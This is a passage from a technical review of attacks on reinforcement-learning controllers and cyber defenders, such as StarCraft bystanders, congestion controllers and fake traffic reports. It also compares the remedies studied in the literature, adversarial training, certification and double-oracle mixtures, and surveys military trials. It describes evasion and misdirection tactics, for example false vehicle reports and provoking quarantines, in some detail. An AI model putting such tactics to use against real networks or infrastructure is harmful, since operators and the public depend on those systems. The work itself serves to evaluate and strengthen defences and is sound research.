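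Retraining the victims against three fixed bystanders raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0 to 80 percent but lowered it without an attack from 95 to 35 percent. The paper's text and table give different maps for this result. Peng and colleagues also tried two existing defences. With CAMP, which protects against small changes to a policy's observations, the victim won only 6 percent of attacked games on the simplest map. With PATROL, which uses game theory to train a policy against adversaries, it won 82 percent of them. That fell to 38 percent after the attacker retrained with a different density of bystanders, still well above the 4 percent of an undefended victim.

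The network equivalent would be a machine that sends permitted traffic while another carries out the intrusion. Such a machine might be hard to identify as part of the attack. Peng and colleagues warn that adding bystanders raises the risk of detection, but do not measure that risk. If the machine is hijacked, its owner bears the consequences when the defence quarantines it.

The attacker's feedback is fairly realistic, because intruders usually find out whether they reached their goal. But the amount of practice is unrealistic, since training on one map took about 2 million episodes, roughly 100 times as many as Meijer's attacker needed against a simulated network defender.

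### Congestion controllers

A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has to estimate the free capacity from signals such as delays and lost packets, which other people's traffic affects. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, with four hand-written ones.

They trained an RL adversary to set the capacity of an emulated link at each step, between 1 and 96 Mbps. With no other limit, it jumped between the extremes, which would make any controller perform badly. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the average change over the last k steps:

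(1/k) Σ |bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁| ≤ δ

Here bᵢ is the capacity at step i, and δ was 48 Mbps. This limit is still loose, since it allows the capacity to move by half its range at every step. The adversary earned more reward when the controller used less of the capacity. Its reward fell if packets spent less time queuing than normal, because a controller can shorten queues by sending less.

For each controller, Chen and colleagues kept the most damaging sequence of capacities and ran all six controllers on it. The table gives the share of capacity each controller used.

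| Controller | Random sequences | Sequence designed against it | Worst of the six sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% |

In the worst case, the learned controllers lost 12 and 7 percentage points, while the hand-written ones lost between 17 and 30. LP, which lost the most, is designed to give way to other traffic. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust and suggest that they respond faster to changes in capacity.

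However, the ranking depends on which sequences are used. On the sequences designed against them, Cubic lost 8 points and Orca lost 10. Four of the six controllers did worse on a sequence designed against another controller than on those designed against them, so the adversary's search had missed more damaging conditions for those four.

Other studies also leave the comparison between learned and hand-written controllers unsettled. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) found that all existing learned controllers underperform when capacity and delay keep changing. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) looked for conditions where one Linux controller does worse than another and found them in 448 of 544 scenarios. Replacing a learned policy with hand-written rules would therefore not remove this kind of weakness.

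Chen and colleagues also retrained Orca, using adversarial sequences 20 percent of the time. It then used 91.7 percent of capacity under adversarial conditions, up from 85.5 percent, with little change under ordinary conditions. Other proportions worked less well. With 10 percent adversarial sequences, Orca used only 80.1 percent of capacity under adversarial conditions. With 80 percent, it used 90.4 percent under adversarial conditions but only 33.7 percent on random sequences. They do not report training a new adversary against the retrained Orca, so the gain may not extend to other adverse conditions.

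The study assumes no deliberate attacker. Someone sharing a link could reduce its free capacity by sending traffic, which takes some resources, but couldn't raise it above the link's limit. A congestion controller can also correct a bad choice quickly, and the usual consequence is a slower transfer. The results are therefore more relevant to flood controllers that adjust rate limits than to a host-level responder, which may get only one chance to stop data theft.

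### False queues at a traffic light

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026) reports an attack on a simulated signal controller at a real junction in Cologne. The controller is a single frozen PPO policy. Every ten seconds, it chooses one of eight signal settings based on 16 numbers, which are the queue length and the front vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. Vehicles report these values by radio.

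The attacker controls the reports from one road and can only add imaginary vehicles to its two lanes, up to 10 or 20 per lane. In the main attack, the attacker observes only that road and the signal setting, and uses a surrogate trained on these observations to decide what to report. The table gives the average wait in seconds, which was 5.3 without an attack.

| Attacker | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
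| --- | --- | --- |
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate based on one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate based on all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum, with no knowledge | 17.5 | 28.4 |

Knowing how the controller worked barely increased the delay an attacker could cause. In a separate test with up to 10 false vehicles per lane, a white-box attacker caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the one-road surrogate. The attacker can only lengthen the reported queue, which attracts more green time, so there is little to gain from knowing how the controller works. An attacker who could raise or lower all 16 numbers increased the wait to 56 seconds, but no one could do that by sending reports from one road.

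Random reports nearly doubled the average wait at the lower budget and tripled it at the higher one, although Saleh and colleagues say that they fail. If the random reports were spread evenly between zero and the cap, they would add only half as many vehicles on average as the maximum rule. Random reports with a cap of 20 did about as much damage as constant reports of 10, so they may be weaker than the maximum rule mostly because they add fewer false vehicles.

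The main target was also unusually vulnerable. Across five separately trained controllers, the lower budget raised the average wait to 11.9 seconds. Even the 27.2-second wait under the attacked controller was shorter than the 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable, which false reports cannot influence.

At the lower budget, the average wait for drivers on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. This is misdirection, much like flooding a workstation in CAGE Challenge 2. An intruder could expect alerts to attract a response without knowing anything about the policy, so keeping the policy secret would do little to prevent crude diversions.

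Knowing the defender's policy probably matters more to an intruder who must also choose which machines to attack and when. For example, the CardiffUni defender kept scripted attackers from disrupting the operational server, but not an attacker trained against it. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender observes only four bits per machine, so an attacker can't keep making one machine look more urgent, as they could with a traffic queue by adding cars.

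The road attack works only while the false reports continue, and the rise in waiting times is easy to notice. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reported queues grow faster than is physically possible. A network defender could check its alerts in a similar way, but these checks would not expose a diversion that uses real attacks. An intruder may also need the diversion to last only a few steps.

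## Experiments that compare remedies

A developer can try to protect a learned defender by making its one policy harder to fool (hardening) or by replacing it with a mixture of policies. Hardening mainly makes the defender less sensitive to small changes in its input, while a mixture mainly makes it less predictable. Both usually involve training against new attackers, so either may also help a defender that trained against too few. Most of the evidence on hardening comes from robots, games and internet transport. Researchers have tested mixtures on security problems, but usually on small or simplified ones.

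### Hardening by adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer trains an attacker against the current policy, trains the policy against that attacker, and repeats. The aim is to find

min over π of max over ν of L(π, ν)

where ν is an attacker who may replace each true state s with any state in B(s), and L is the defender's expected loss. KEEP went through one round of this kind of training and the Go program KataGo through nine, after which a new attacker still beat KataGo.

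In their 2020 paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a penalty instead of a trained attacker. They add this term to the ordinary training loss:

κ × max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

Here D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true state and the false one, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. If κ is too large, training favours a policy that ignores its input, like the coin-flipping policy in the three-state example, because that policy's action probabilities never change. The paper's tests used simulated robots and video games, not computer networks.

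A defender can also allow for deception when it chooses an action. It considers every true state that could lie behind the observation and picks the action with the best worst case. This is the idea behind the pessimistic Q-learning of Venkatesh and colleagues. Suppose a machine looks clean but may be compromised, and the defender's estimated values are:

| Action | If the machine is clean | If it is compromised | Worst case |
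| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Restore | −1 | −2 | −2 |

A defender that trusts the observation waits and may lose 10, while a pessimistic defender restores the machine and loses at most 2. But the pessimistic defender also restores clean machines whenever it can't rule out a compromise, so an attacker could disrupt legitimate users by making many machines look suspicious. Protection against evasion can therefore make misdirection easier, and a test that covers only evasion would not reveal this.

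### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the input can do more than a stated amount of damage, whereas testing with a trained attacker only shows that a certain amount is possible.

For a single decision, the proof bounds how much the neural network's outputs can change. Suppose a detector scores "malicious" 1.5 points above "benign", and a change of 1 in any feature moves that gap by at most 1. If an attacker can change five features by up to 0.03 each, the gap can narrow by at most 0.15, so the label is certain to stay "malicious". If the attacker can change all 76 features, the gap might narrow by 2.28, so the proof fails. An attack may still be impossible, because the bound may overestimate the combined effect of the changes.

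Smoothing gives a guarantee for a whole episode. The defender adds random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each observation before the policy receives it. Suppose this noisy defender protects a server with probability p when nobody interferes. An attacker then alters the observations, and the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in the episode is at most Δ. The defender still protects the server with a probability of at least

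Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The guarantee works because changes that are small compared with the noise produce inputs that the policy might well have received anyway.

With p = 95 percent and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 74 percent for Δ = 0.1, 36 percent for Δ = 0.2 and 9 percent for Δ = 0.3. A change of size 0.03 at each of 100 steps brings Δ to 0.3, so the guarantee is weak against an attacker who makes small changes throughout a long intrusion. For a given p, more noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the defender worse at its ordinary work.

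CAGE Challenge 2 is a particularly poor fit for this method because its observations consist of bits, and flipping one bit is a change of size 1. With σ = 0.5, one flipped bit in a whole episode lowers the guarantee from 95 to 36 percent. Noise of that size would also push about 16 percent of the bits, or around eight of the 52 at every step, past the midpoint between 0 and 1, so the defender would probably not reach 95 percent even without an attack.

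These certificates cover changes to what the defender observes, not changes to the network itself. CAMP, which builds on smoothing, trains a policy so that its certificate covers larger changes. CAMP failed against the StarCraft II bystanders, but this is consistent with its certificate, because the bystanders moved real units instead of slightly altering the victim's observations. The certificate also doesn't cover an intruder who floods a workstation, for the same reason. Certification suits flow-by-flow detectors better, provided the changes it covers match what an attacker can do to real traffic.

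### The double-oracle algorithm

A developer who wants to use a mixture has to find policies worth including and decide how often to use each one. The double-oracle algorithm does both. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, apply it to a security team's choice of which alerts to investigate. The algorithm starts with a small set of policies for each side and repeats three steps:

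1. Work out the defender's loss for every pairing of policies in the two sets, and find the equilibrium of that small game.
2. Find each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
3. Add each best response that improves on the equilibrium to its side's set, and return to step 1. If neither does, stop.

In a zero-sum game, the first step is a linear program that ordinary software can solve quickly. It finds the weights wᵢ that minimise v while satisfying

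Σᵢ wᵢ L(πᵢ, σⱼ) ≤ v for every attacker strategy σⱼ in the set

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution is the mixture with the smallest worst-case loss against the attackers found so far.

In the two-path game, suppose the defender starts with "always inspect B" and the attacker with "always use B".

| Round | Defender's set | Attacker's set | Equilibrium of the small game | Defender's loss | Addition |
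| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Inspect B | Use B | Inspect B against use B | 0 | Attacker adds A |
| 2 | Inspect B | Use A, use B | Inspect B against use A | 10 | Defender adds A |
| 3 | Inspect A, inspect B | Use A, use B | Inspect A with probability 5/7; use A with probability 2/7 | 2.86 | None |

After two rounds of additions, the algorithm finds the equilibrium in the third round and confirms that neither side can improve on it. It succeeds because it adds "inspect A" without discarding "inspect B".

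### When the best responses are only approximate

The algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a finite game if it uses exact best responses. Nobody can compute these for a realistic network simulator, so researchers train approximate ones with reinforcement learning. Eghtesad and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds with approximate responses.

Suppose the attacker's training run in round 1 never discovers path A. Neither side then has anything to add, so the algorithm stops and returns "always inspect B" with a measured exploitability of 0, although the true figure is 7.14. Measured exploitability is therefore only a lower bound. Poor training of the defender makes the underestimate worse, because it makes the unavoidable loss look larger than it is and so hides some of the avoidable loss.

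In the CAGE Challenge 2 experiments, attackers trained on the usual reward barely harmed CardiffUni. A double-oracle run that relied on them might therefore have missed the weakness that the staged reward exposed.

### Choosing which alerts to investigate

In Tong and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses which attacks to launch in each period, and the defender then decides how many alerts of each type to inspect. An attack fails if the defender inspects any alert that the attack raised. The attacker knows the defender's mixture of policies, all waiting alerts and every past inspection, but not which policy the defender has just drawn.

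In the network test, they ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic. They multiplied the false alarms by 100 to represent a larger network, which gave about 92,000 in each 30-minute period. In the main setting, the defender could inspect 1,000 alerts. The learned mixture did about 50 percent better than splitting inspections equally among the alert types, and the equal split did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

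The published data show why the fixed priorities failed. The two alert types with top priority produce about 48,000 false alarms per period, so a defender who works down the list never gets past them. Four of the seven attacks, including password guessing and port scans, raise no alerts of either type. An attacker who knows the list can use those four without any risk of an inspection. With an equal split, the defender would inspect 143 of the roughly 1,600 alerts in the category that attacks on websites trigger. Such an attack raises six of them, so it escapes with a probability of about

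(1 − 143/1,606)⁶ ≈ 57 percent

This is good evidence against a predictable list but weaker evidence for a mixture of learned policies. The equal split already picks alerts at random, so the learned defender's further gain must come largely from adjusting its inspections to the waiting alerts and the likely attacks.

Tong and colleagues trained an attacker against every defence they compared, including the simple ones, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the same training method produced both the attackers and the mixture, so the attackers may miss weaknesses that the method also missed when building the mixture. The mixture was also the best of the three defences against two simpler attackers that did not adapt to it. When the defender misjudged the attacker's resources, the mixture's performance fell by only about 5 percent.

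The attackers could choose among attacks but not disguise them, because each attack always raised the same alerts. Tong and colleagues also left out distributed denial-of-service attacks because these raised no Suricata alerts, which means that no rule for choosing alerts could catch them.

In a second test, on credit-card fraud, the learned mixture typically lost at least 25 percent less than the alternatives, including RIO, an earlier game-theoretic method that plans one period at a time. But RIO did 8 to 13 percent better than the mixture against a greedy attacker who picked the most valuable frauds. An attacker who adapted to RIO could make it perform nearly 18 percent worse.

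### Deciding which servers to rebuild

Eghtesad and colleagues study a game in which the defender protects ten servers and can rebuild one at a time. They started the double-oracle algorithm with hand-written rules for both sides and added deep Q-networks as best responses. The table gives the defender's score, where higher is better. The probe-count rule rebuilds a server after more than seven probes or after a period without any.

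| Attacker | Rebuild at random | Probe-count rule | Learned mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 95.8 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Probes the server it has probed most | 67.1 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| Probes at random | 76.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Probes only while it controls less than half the servers | 81.3 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| Learned mixture | 55.3 | 91.3 | 92.4 |

The learned mixture did much better than random rebuilding, but the probe-count rule beat it against all four hand-written attackers. The mixture beat the rule only against the learned attacker, by 1.1 points. Six runs of the algorithm with the same game settings produced equilibrium scores from 87.3 to 90.2, so random variation could easily account for that lead.

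The learned attacker had trained against the defender's mixture, not against the probe-count rule. An attacker trained against the rule might do much more damage to it. The table doesn't include that test, so it can't show whether the mixture has the better worst case, which is the main reason for using a mixture.

The learned mixture also scored lower against the three simple attackers who sent probes than against the learned attacker. An exact equilibrium would rule this out in a zero-sum game, but this game isn't zero-sum. Each probe lowers the attacker's score and offline servers raise it, so an attacker who wastes probes may lower both sides' scores. An equilibrium in such a game protects against attackers with the assumed aims, but an intruder with different aims may do more damage.

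### Scaling up to larger networks

In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) apply the double-oracle algorithm to a simulated company network. Their test case is based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The defender earns points for work the machines complete and loses points for compromised machines and defensive actions. In one version, the attacker also has a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the defender. The table gives the defender's average payoffs against the learned attacker in that version.

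| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned mixture | −32 | 612 |
| Random actions | −73 | 645 |
| None | −108 | 954 |
| Weekly scan and monthly reset | −1,500 | 780 |

The fixed schedule did far worse than no defence at all, because resets throw away completed work. The mixture's lead over no defence is therefore a more useful measure than its very large lead over the schedule. In this version, the mixture also cut the attacker's gains by more than a third.

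Without the zero-day exploit, the defender's payoff was still better with the mixture (−15) than with no defence (−38), but the attacker also gained slightly more (1,328 compared with 1,274). Both can happen because the defender's reward counts completed work as well as security. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of work or the penalty for defensive actions, the equilibrium defender scanned less, and in extreme cases it stopped defending. A policy close to equilibrium can therefore allow intrusions that a company would want to stop.

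The experiments also did not include a new attacker trained against each baseline. In the version without the zero-day, an attacker who chose actions at random gained 1,044 against the fixed schedule, more than the learned attacker's 840. The search for best responses can miss an attack that is worthwhile only when it targets two machines together, because the search evaluates actions on each machine separately and then combines them.

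That search becomes slow on large networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) speed it up with MetaDOAR, described in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, which uses a small neural network to choose the machines most worth acting on. With 10,000 machines, it considers four at each step. If ignoring the others never loses more than d in long-term value at any one step, the total loss is at most d/(1 − γ), or 100d when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The bound is of little practical use without an estimate of d.

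MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff per machine at every network size from 10 to 10,000. At 1,000 machines it scored 0.14, twice as high as the method it builds on. These results come from only two training runs per setting. The score also averages the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so a successful attacker raises it. The results show that the algorithm can run on a large network, but not that it produces a defender that is harder to exploit.

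### Reducing the number of simulations

The first step of the algorithm takes a lot of computation because each pairing of policies needs its own simulated episodes. With 14 policies on each side, there are 196 pairings, and running four episodes for each requires 784 episodes. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) reduce this computation by simulating only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the results of the rest.

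To check an equilibrium, the algorithm needs every policy's result against the policies that the other side actually uses. If the defender has n policies and uses s of them, and the attacker has m and uses t, the number of pairings is

nt + ms − st

If each side has 21 policies and uses two of them, that is 80 of the 441 pairings. If each side uses 12, it is 360, and the saving is much smaller.

The new method used 256 episodes, compared with 784 for full simulation. In one artificial game, the resulting exploitability was 2.4 percent of the payoff range, compared with 3.6 percent for full simulation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers among battlefields, full simulation did better, with 4.5 percent compared with the new method's 8.2 percent. On CyGym and a related simulator, the new method had the lowest exploitability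 at the smallest budgets of all the methods tested.

For the two security simulators, Lanier and colleagues used fixed sets of six or seven policies per side and measured exploitability as how much a player could gain by switching to another policy in the set. They conclude that an analyst can state how exploitable a defence is without simulating the full game, but this holds only for attackers in the set.

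### Deciding when to respond

A simpler game makes the search for best responses more reliable. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, reduce intrusion response to decisions about timing. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to end it, and follows a fixed script in between. The defender has seven responses that it must use in order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all traffic at the gateway. It uses the intrusion detector's alerts to update its belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way.

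They prove that, if larger alert totals are consistently stronger evidence of an intrusion, the defender has a best response with a simple form. When it has l responses left, it uses the next one if

b ≥ αₗ

The threshold αₗ never falls as the defender uses up its responses, so the defender needs at least as much evidence to block the gateway as to revoke a certificate. Seven numbers are enough to describe the defender's best response, and fourteen describe the attacker's under similar conditions, whereas a neural-network policy may have thousands of parameters.

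Hammar and Stadler use fictitious self-play to find a mixture. In each round, both sides learn a best response to the other's current strategy. Each side's new strategy is to choose at random, with equal weights, from all the best responses it has learned so far. The double-oracle algorithm instead calculates the weights. The process stops when the estimated exploitability falls below a chosen level. Hammar and Stadler report that their algorithm outperformed a leading alternative on this problem.

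With so few numbers to search over, a training run is less likely to miss a strong attack, so the exploitability estimate is more trustworthy than one from a large simulator. But it covers only an attacker who changes the timing, not one who switches to exploits that raise fewer alerts. Hammar and Stadler estimated how alerts behave from an emulated network of 31 devices running real services and intrusion-detection software, and they also tested the learned strategies there. This is more realistic than using invented detection rates, although the measurements still depend on the scripted attacks.

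### Is it the mixture that helps?

The experiments on alerts, server rebuilding and CyGym compare learned mixtures with hand-written rules, random choices or earlier planning methods. None includes a single learned policy trained against the same attackers, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from mixing, learning or more varied training. As the theory section explained, a single randomised policy with memory can match any mixture, so the advantage may come from how the double-oracle algorithm finds opponents.

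A more informative experiment would compare three defenders: the full mixture, the best single policy in it, and one randomising policy that has memory and was trained against all the attackers the algorithm found. The experimenter would train several new attackers against each defender, using a different method from the one that built the mixture. If the new attackers did much more damage to the best single policy than to the other two, that would be good evidence that predictability was the problem.

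The timing of the random draw also matters. Tong and colleagues draw one policy per episode during training but suggest drawing again in every period when the system is in use. Redrawing that often probably does little harm in their game, because each period brings new alerts. It would do more harm in the two-path game where an inspection takes two steps. If the defender drew again at the second step, it would complete an inspection of A only 25 times in 49, and the worst-case loss would rise from 2.86 to 4.90. Keeping one draw for too long is also a mistake, since an attacker who has watched a few responses may work out which policy is in use.

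### Costs

Most of the extra computation happens during training. Each best response in the alert experiments took 200,000 simulated steps, and the algorithm needed fewer than 15 rounds, usually fewer than ten. Fourteen rounds, with one training run per side in each, would take only 5.6 million steps. Eghtesad and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours per run and around four runs per side. They reported a total of six hours, although eight runs one after another would take 12.

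Training in a harder simulator would take more computation. Potteiger and colleagues trained four attackers for 1.25 million steps each in CAGE Challenge 2 and kept the best one. If every best response needed the same 5 million steps, ten rounds for both sides would take 100 million, not counting the simulations to compare the policies. After training, a mixture adds little overhead, since the defender only has to store several policies and draw one.

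The mixture may also do worse against ordinary attackers, as it did against the greedy fraudster and the simple server attackers. Whether to accept that depends on how many attackers will study the defence. In the two-path game, suppose a fraction q of attackers adapt to the defender and the rest always use path B. "Always inspect B" loses 10q on average, while the equilibrium mixture loses 2.86 whatever q is. The mixture is therefore better if q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Below that, "always inspect B" has the lowest average loss of any probability of inspecting A, even though it is the most exploitable policy.

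## Reviews of the research and reports from the field

Whether a mixture of policies is worthwhile depends on how many attackers study the defences they face, and there is little field evidence on that. Reviews can at least show how often researchers test defences against such attackers, and field reports can show where learned defenders are in use.

### Counting the weaknesses in 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues started from 1,603 papers and kept the 363 that had appeared in a highly ranked venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 were long enough, in English, and applied deep reinforcement learning to a security problem as their main contribution. Two reviewers independently scored each of the 66 on 11 "pitfalls", marking each pitfall as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder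 score when the evidence was unclear.

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, counting partial pitfalls the same as full ones. Adding up the published percentages for each type gives about 3.0 full and 2.8 partial pitfalls per paper. Five of the 11 pitfalls bear most directly on evasion and misdirection.

| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
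| Does not handle a changing environment | 34.9% | 19.7% | Weakness against unfamiliar attackers |
| Ignores the fact that part of the network's state is hidden | 30.3% | 30.3% | Blind spots |
| Does not analyse variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | Policies much weaker than the one tested |
| Uses an oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% | Reliance on features of the simulator |
| Makes assumptions that fail in practice | 15.2% | 13.6% | Need for information that a real defender lacks |

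The most common fault in the first row was assuming that other actors never change their behaviour, as when a network defender trains against a fixed attacker. The remaining 30 papers either handled change adequately or studied a task that involved none.

These percentages describe how researchers build and test their systems, not how often those systems fail. A paper that uses one scripted attacker gets the same mark whether its defender would fail against a new attacker or withstand it. McFadden and colleagues' MiniCAGE experiment shows that a change of attacker can do serious damage, but they tested their own defenders, not those in the 66 papers.

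The percentages also cover much more than network defence. Only 22 of the papers concern intrusion detection or autonomous network defence, while 31 are about training a program to evade detectors, find software flaws or break into networks. McFadden and colleagues do not publish scores for individual papers, so the 23 that failed to handle change could include all or none of the seven papers on autonomous defence.

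The review excludes multi-agent reinforcement learning, which it treats as a separate field. This leaves out many studies in which attacker and defender learn together, although at least one of the seven defence papers trains both sides. The figures may therefore overstate how often researchers in general assume a fixed attacker. The preference for well-cited papers probably has the opposite effect, if less prominent work is less careful.

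A study can avoid all 11 pitfalls and still miss an intrusion because of how the simulator scores each step. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that the usual reward depends on the network's condition at the end of the step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender cleans it within the same step, neither the reward nor the next observation records the compromise. They instead count compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and use the larger number. This matters if the intruder needs only a moment on the machine, for example to copy a password file.

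### Expert guidance on training environments

The guidance by Hicks and colleagues came out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They accept fixed attackers for early experiments because these make faults easier to find, but warn that a defender trained only against them is likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. They recommend using attackers that behave partly at random, switch strategies and adapt, and training attacker and defender against each other where feasible.

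The guidance also criticises "magic" observations, which no real sensor could supply, such as a list of the machines an intruder controls. A defender trained on these would lose its main source of information on a real network. Adding measurements does not always help, because irrelevant ones can give an attacker more to manipulate.

On a real network, actions take different lengths of time, and an intruder may wait months before doing anything harmful. A defender trained in 100-step episodes can't learn from consequences that come after an episode ends.

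Hicks and colleagues recommend testing over several training runs and recording which machines are attacked and where the defender acts. However, they do not recommend training a new attacker against the finished defender, an important omission because this test exposed CardiffUni. An attacker that learns during the defender's training cannot replace this test, because the defender has already adapted to it.

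This is all expert opinion, not experimental evidence, and parts of it are not new. Hicks and colleagues mention FARLAND, a 2021 training environment in which the attacker could manipulate the defender's observations.

### British military trials

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded one of the best-documented attempts to move learned defenders out of simulators. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) ran from March 2022 to March 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype called VIRA that ran on a physical testbed of sensors, servers, laptops and a robot. VIRA can take containment actions itself or recommend them to an operator who isn't a security expert.

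Miles and colleagues tested VIRA against what they call a "real" cyber-attack. VIRA blocked connections when the attacker set up a remote-control channel, when it scanned the network and when it tried to guess passwords. They judged all three responses suitable, although in two of them VIRA first dismissed an alert. They do not report how many trials they ran, or any trial in which the attacker adapted to VIRA.

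Other results from the programme suggest that an adaptive attacker would have found weaknesses. Most of its projects had used no more than five network layouts or attackers, which led to overfitting. No trained defender had protected a network of more than about 20 machines. In a simulated ship's control system, defenders found winning strategies more than 95 percent of the time when they received only 75 percent of the alerts. But those alerts went missing at random, and an intruder would try to suppress the most important ones.

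One of the programme's studies recommended work on approximate best responses to limit how far an attacker could exploit a defender. The programme also trained attackers and defenders together, but only in simulation.

A later ARCD project trained several defenders in a simulator and moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a test network of virtual machines and hardware. QinetiQ evaluated the defenders, and its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) reports tests against two types of attacker but does not describe either as adaptive. QinetiQ also checked whether the defender disrupted the network when there was no attack, which is a useful baseline for misdirection but doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately provokes the defender. It found differences between the simulator and PalisAIDE, and concluded that more varied training could make such defenders more robust.

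Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led ARCD's research on new concepts, reports a further demonstration on a representative military industrial control system in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025). Military users also tried prototypes with different degrees of autonomy. A 2025 Frazer-Nash newsletter gives "Full Auto" defence as the aim, but describes several of the resulting tools as ready to support human defenders.

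Military defenders might well use frozen policies. In a conference poster, Frazer-Nash (2024) explains that these defenders will probably run on equipment in the field, where poor connections and safety and security rules limit retraining. Frazer-Nash also expects military opponents to have more resources and use more new attacks, so a frozen policy would face the attackers best able to study it.

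### Other systems outside the simulator

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, restrict their PPO defenders to information that a real intrusion detector could supply, but test them in a simulation, CAGE Challenge 4.

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defender that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained on measured traffic. They built an emulated industrial network, attacked it repeatedly over 14 days, and collected 40,000 measurements of 30 seconds each. The defender receives six packet counts per interval. It can do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset every computer in two subnets.

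Packet counts are among the easiest measurements for an attacker to influence, and a reset can interrupt the plant. An intruder might therefore provoke outages by imitating the traffic of a more advanced attack, though Pogorelec reports no such test. The best version of the defender keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them using a model of the attacker's behaviour. An attacker who behaves differently could make those guesses wrong even if every packet count is accurate. The researchers did not study other types of attack, and a trial on an industrial testbed is only planned.

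The US defence research agency DARPA (2022) launched a programme called CASTLE to build realistic network environments and train defenders in them. Its announcement describes the programme's aims but reports no results. In an earlier report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that RL defenders still faced many challenges before they could be used operationally.

Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that US Army Cyber Command now uses AI agents on the Army's live network, after training them in an isolated environment. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before its next task, and the command plans to loosen the restrictions gradually. Lawrence does not say whether the agents use reinforcement learning, so they may have little in common with the controllers tested in simulators.

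Evidence on commercial products is more limited. Miles and colleagues say that some security platforms have begun to use machine learning to choose responses, but do not say that any use reinforcement learning.

| System | Where it ran | Human control | Attackers in the reported tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIRA | Physical testbed | Acts itself or advises an operator | One attack with several stages |
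| ARCD defender in PalisAIDE | Virtual machines and hardware | Not stated | Two types, not described as adaptive |
| KTH defender | Emulated industrial network | Acts itself | Repeated attacks, not described as adaptive |
| FOE-Dreamer | Emulated office network | Acts itself | Two fixed scripts |
| US Army agents (method not stated) | The Army's own network | People check the work | Not stated |

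None of these reports describes a test against an attacker that adapted to the defender. Hammar and Stadler came closest, with an attacker that could adapt its timing but not its exploits.

Human approval of the policy's actions would help more against misdirection than against evasion. An operator could refuse to quarantine a hospital's computers, for example, but when the policy misses an intrusion, there is no proposed action to refuse. Approval also takes time, and an attacker who triggers many proposals could exhaust the operator.

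### Learning on a running network

Du and Kiekintveld describe in detail what it takes to train a defender without a simulator. They call their testbed an "operational network", but it has no real users or intruders.

The defender, FOE-Dreamer, receives new data every five seconds. Isolating a machine takes less than a second and rebooting one takes two to six, so the policy learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. After each episode of about eight minutes, restoring the machines takes another 35 to 90 seconds. This lowers the maximum number of episodes in three days from about 4,100 to between 3,500 and 3,900. A company couldn't return its working network to a saved state every eight minutes.

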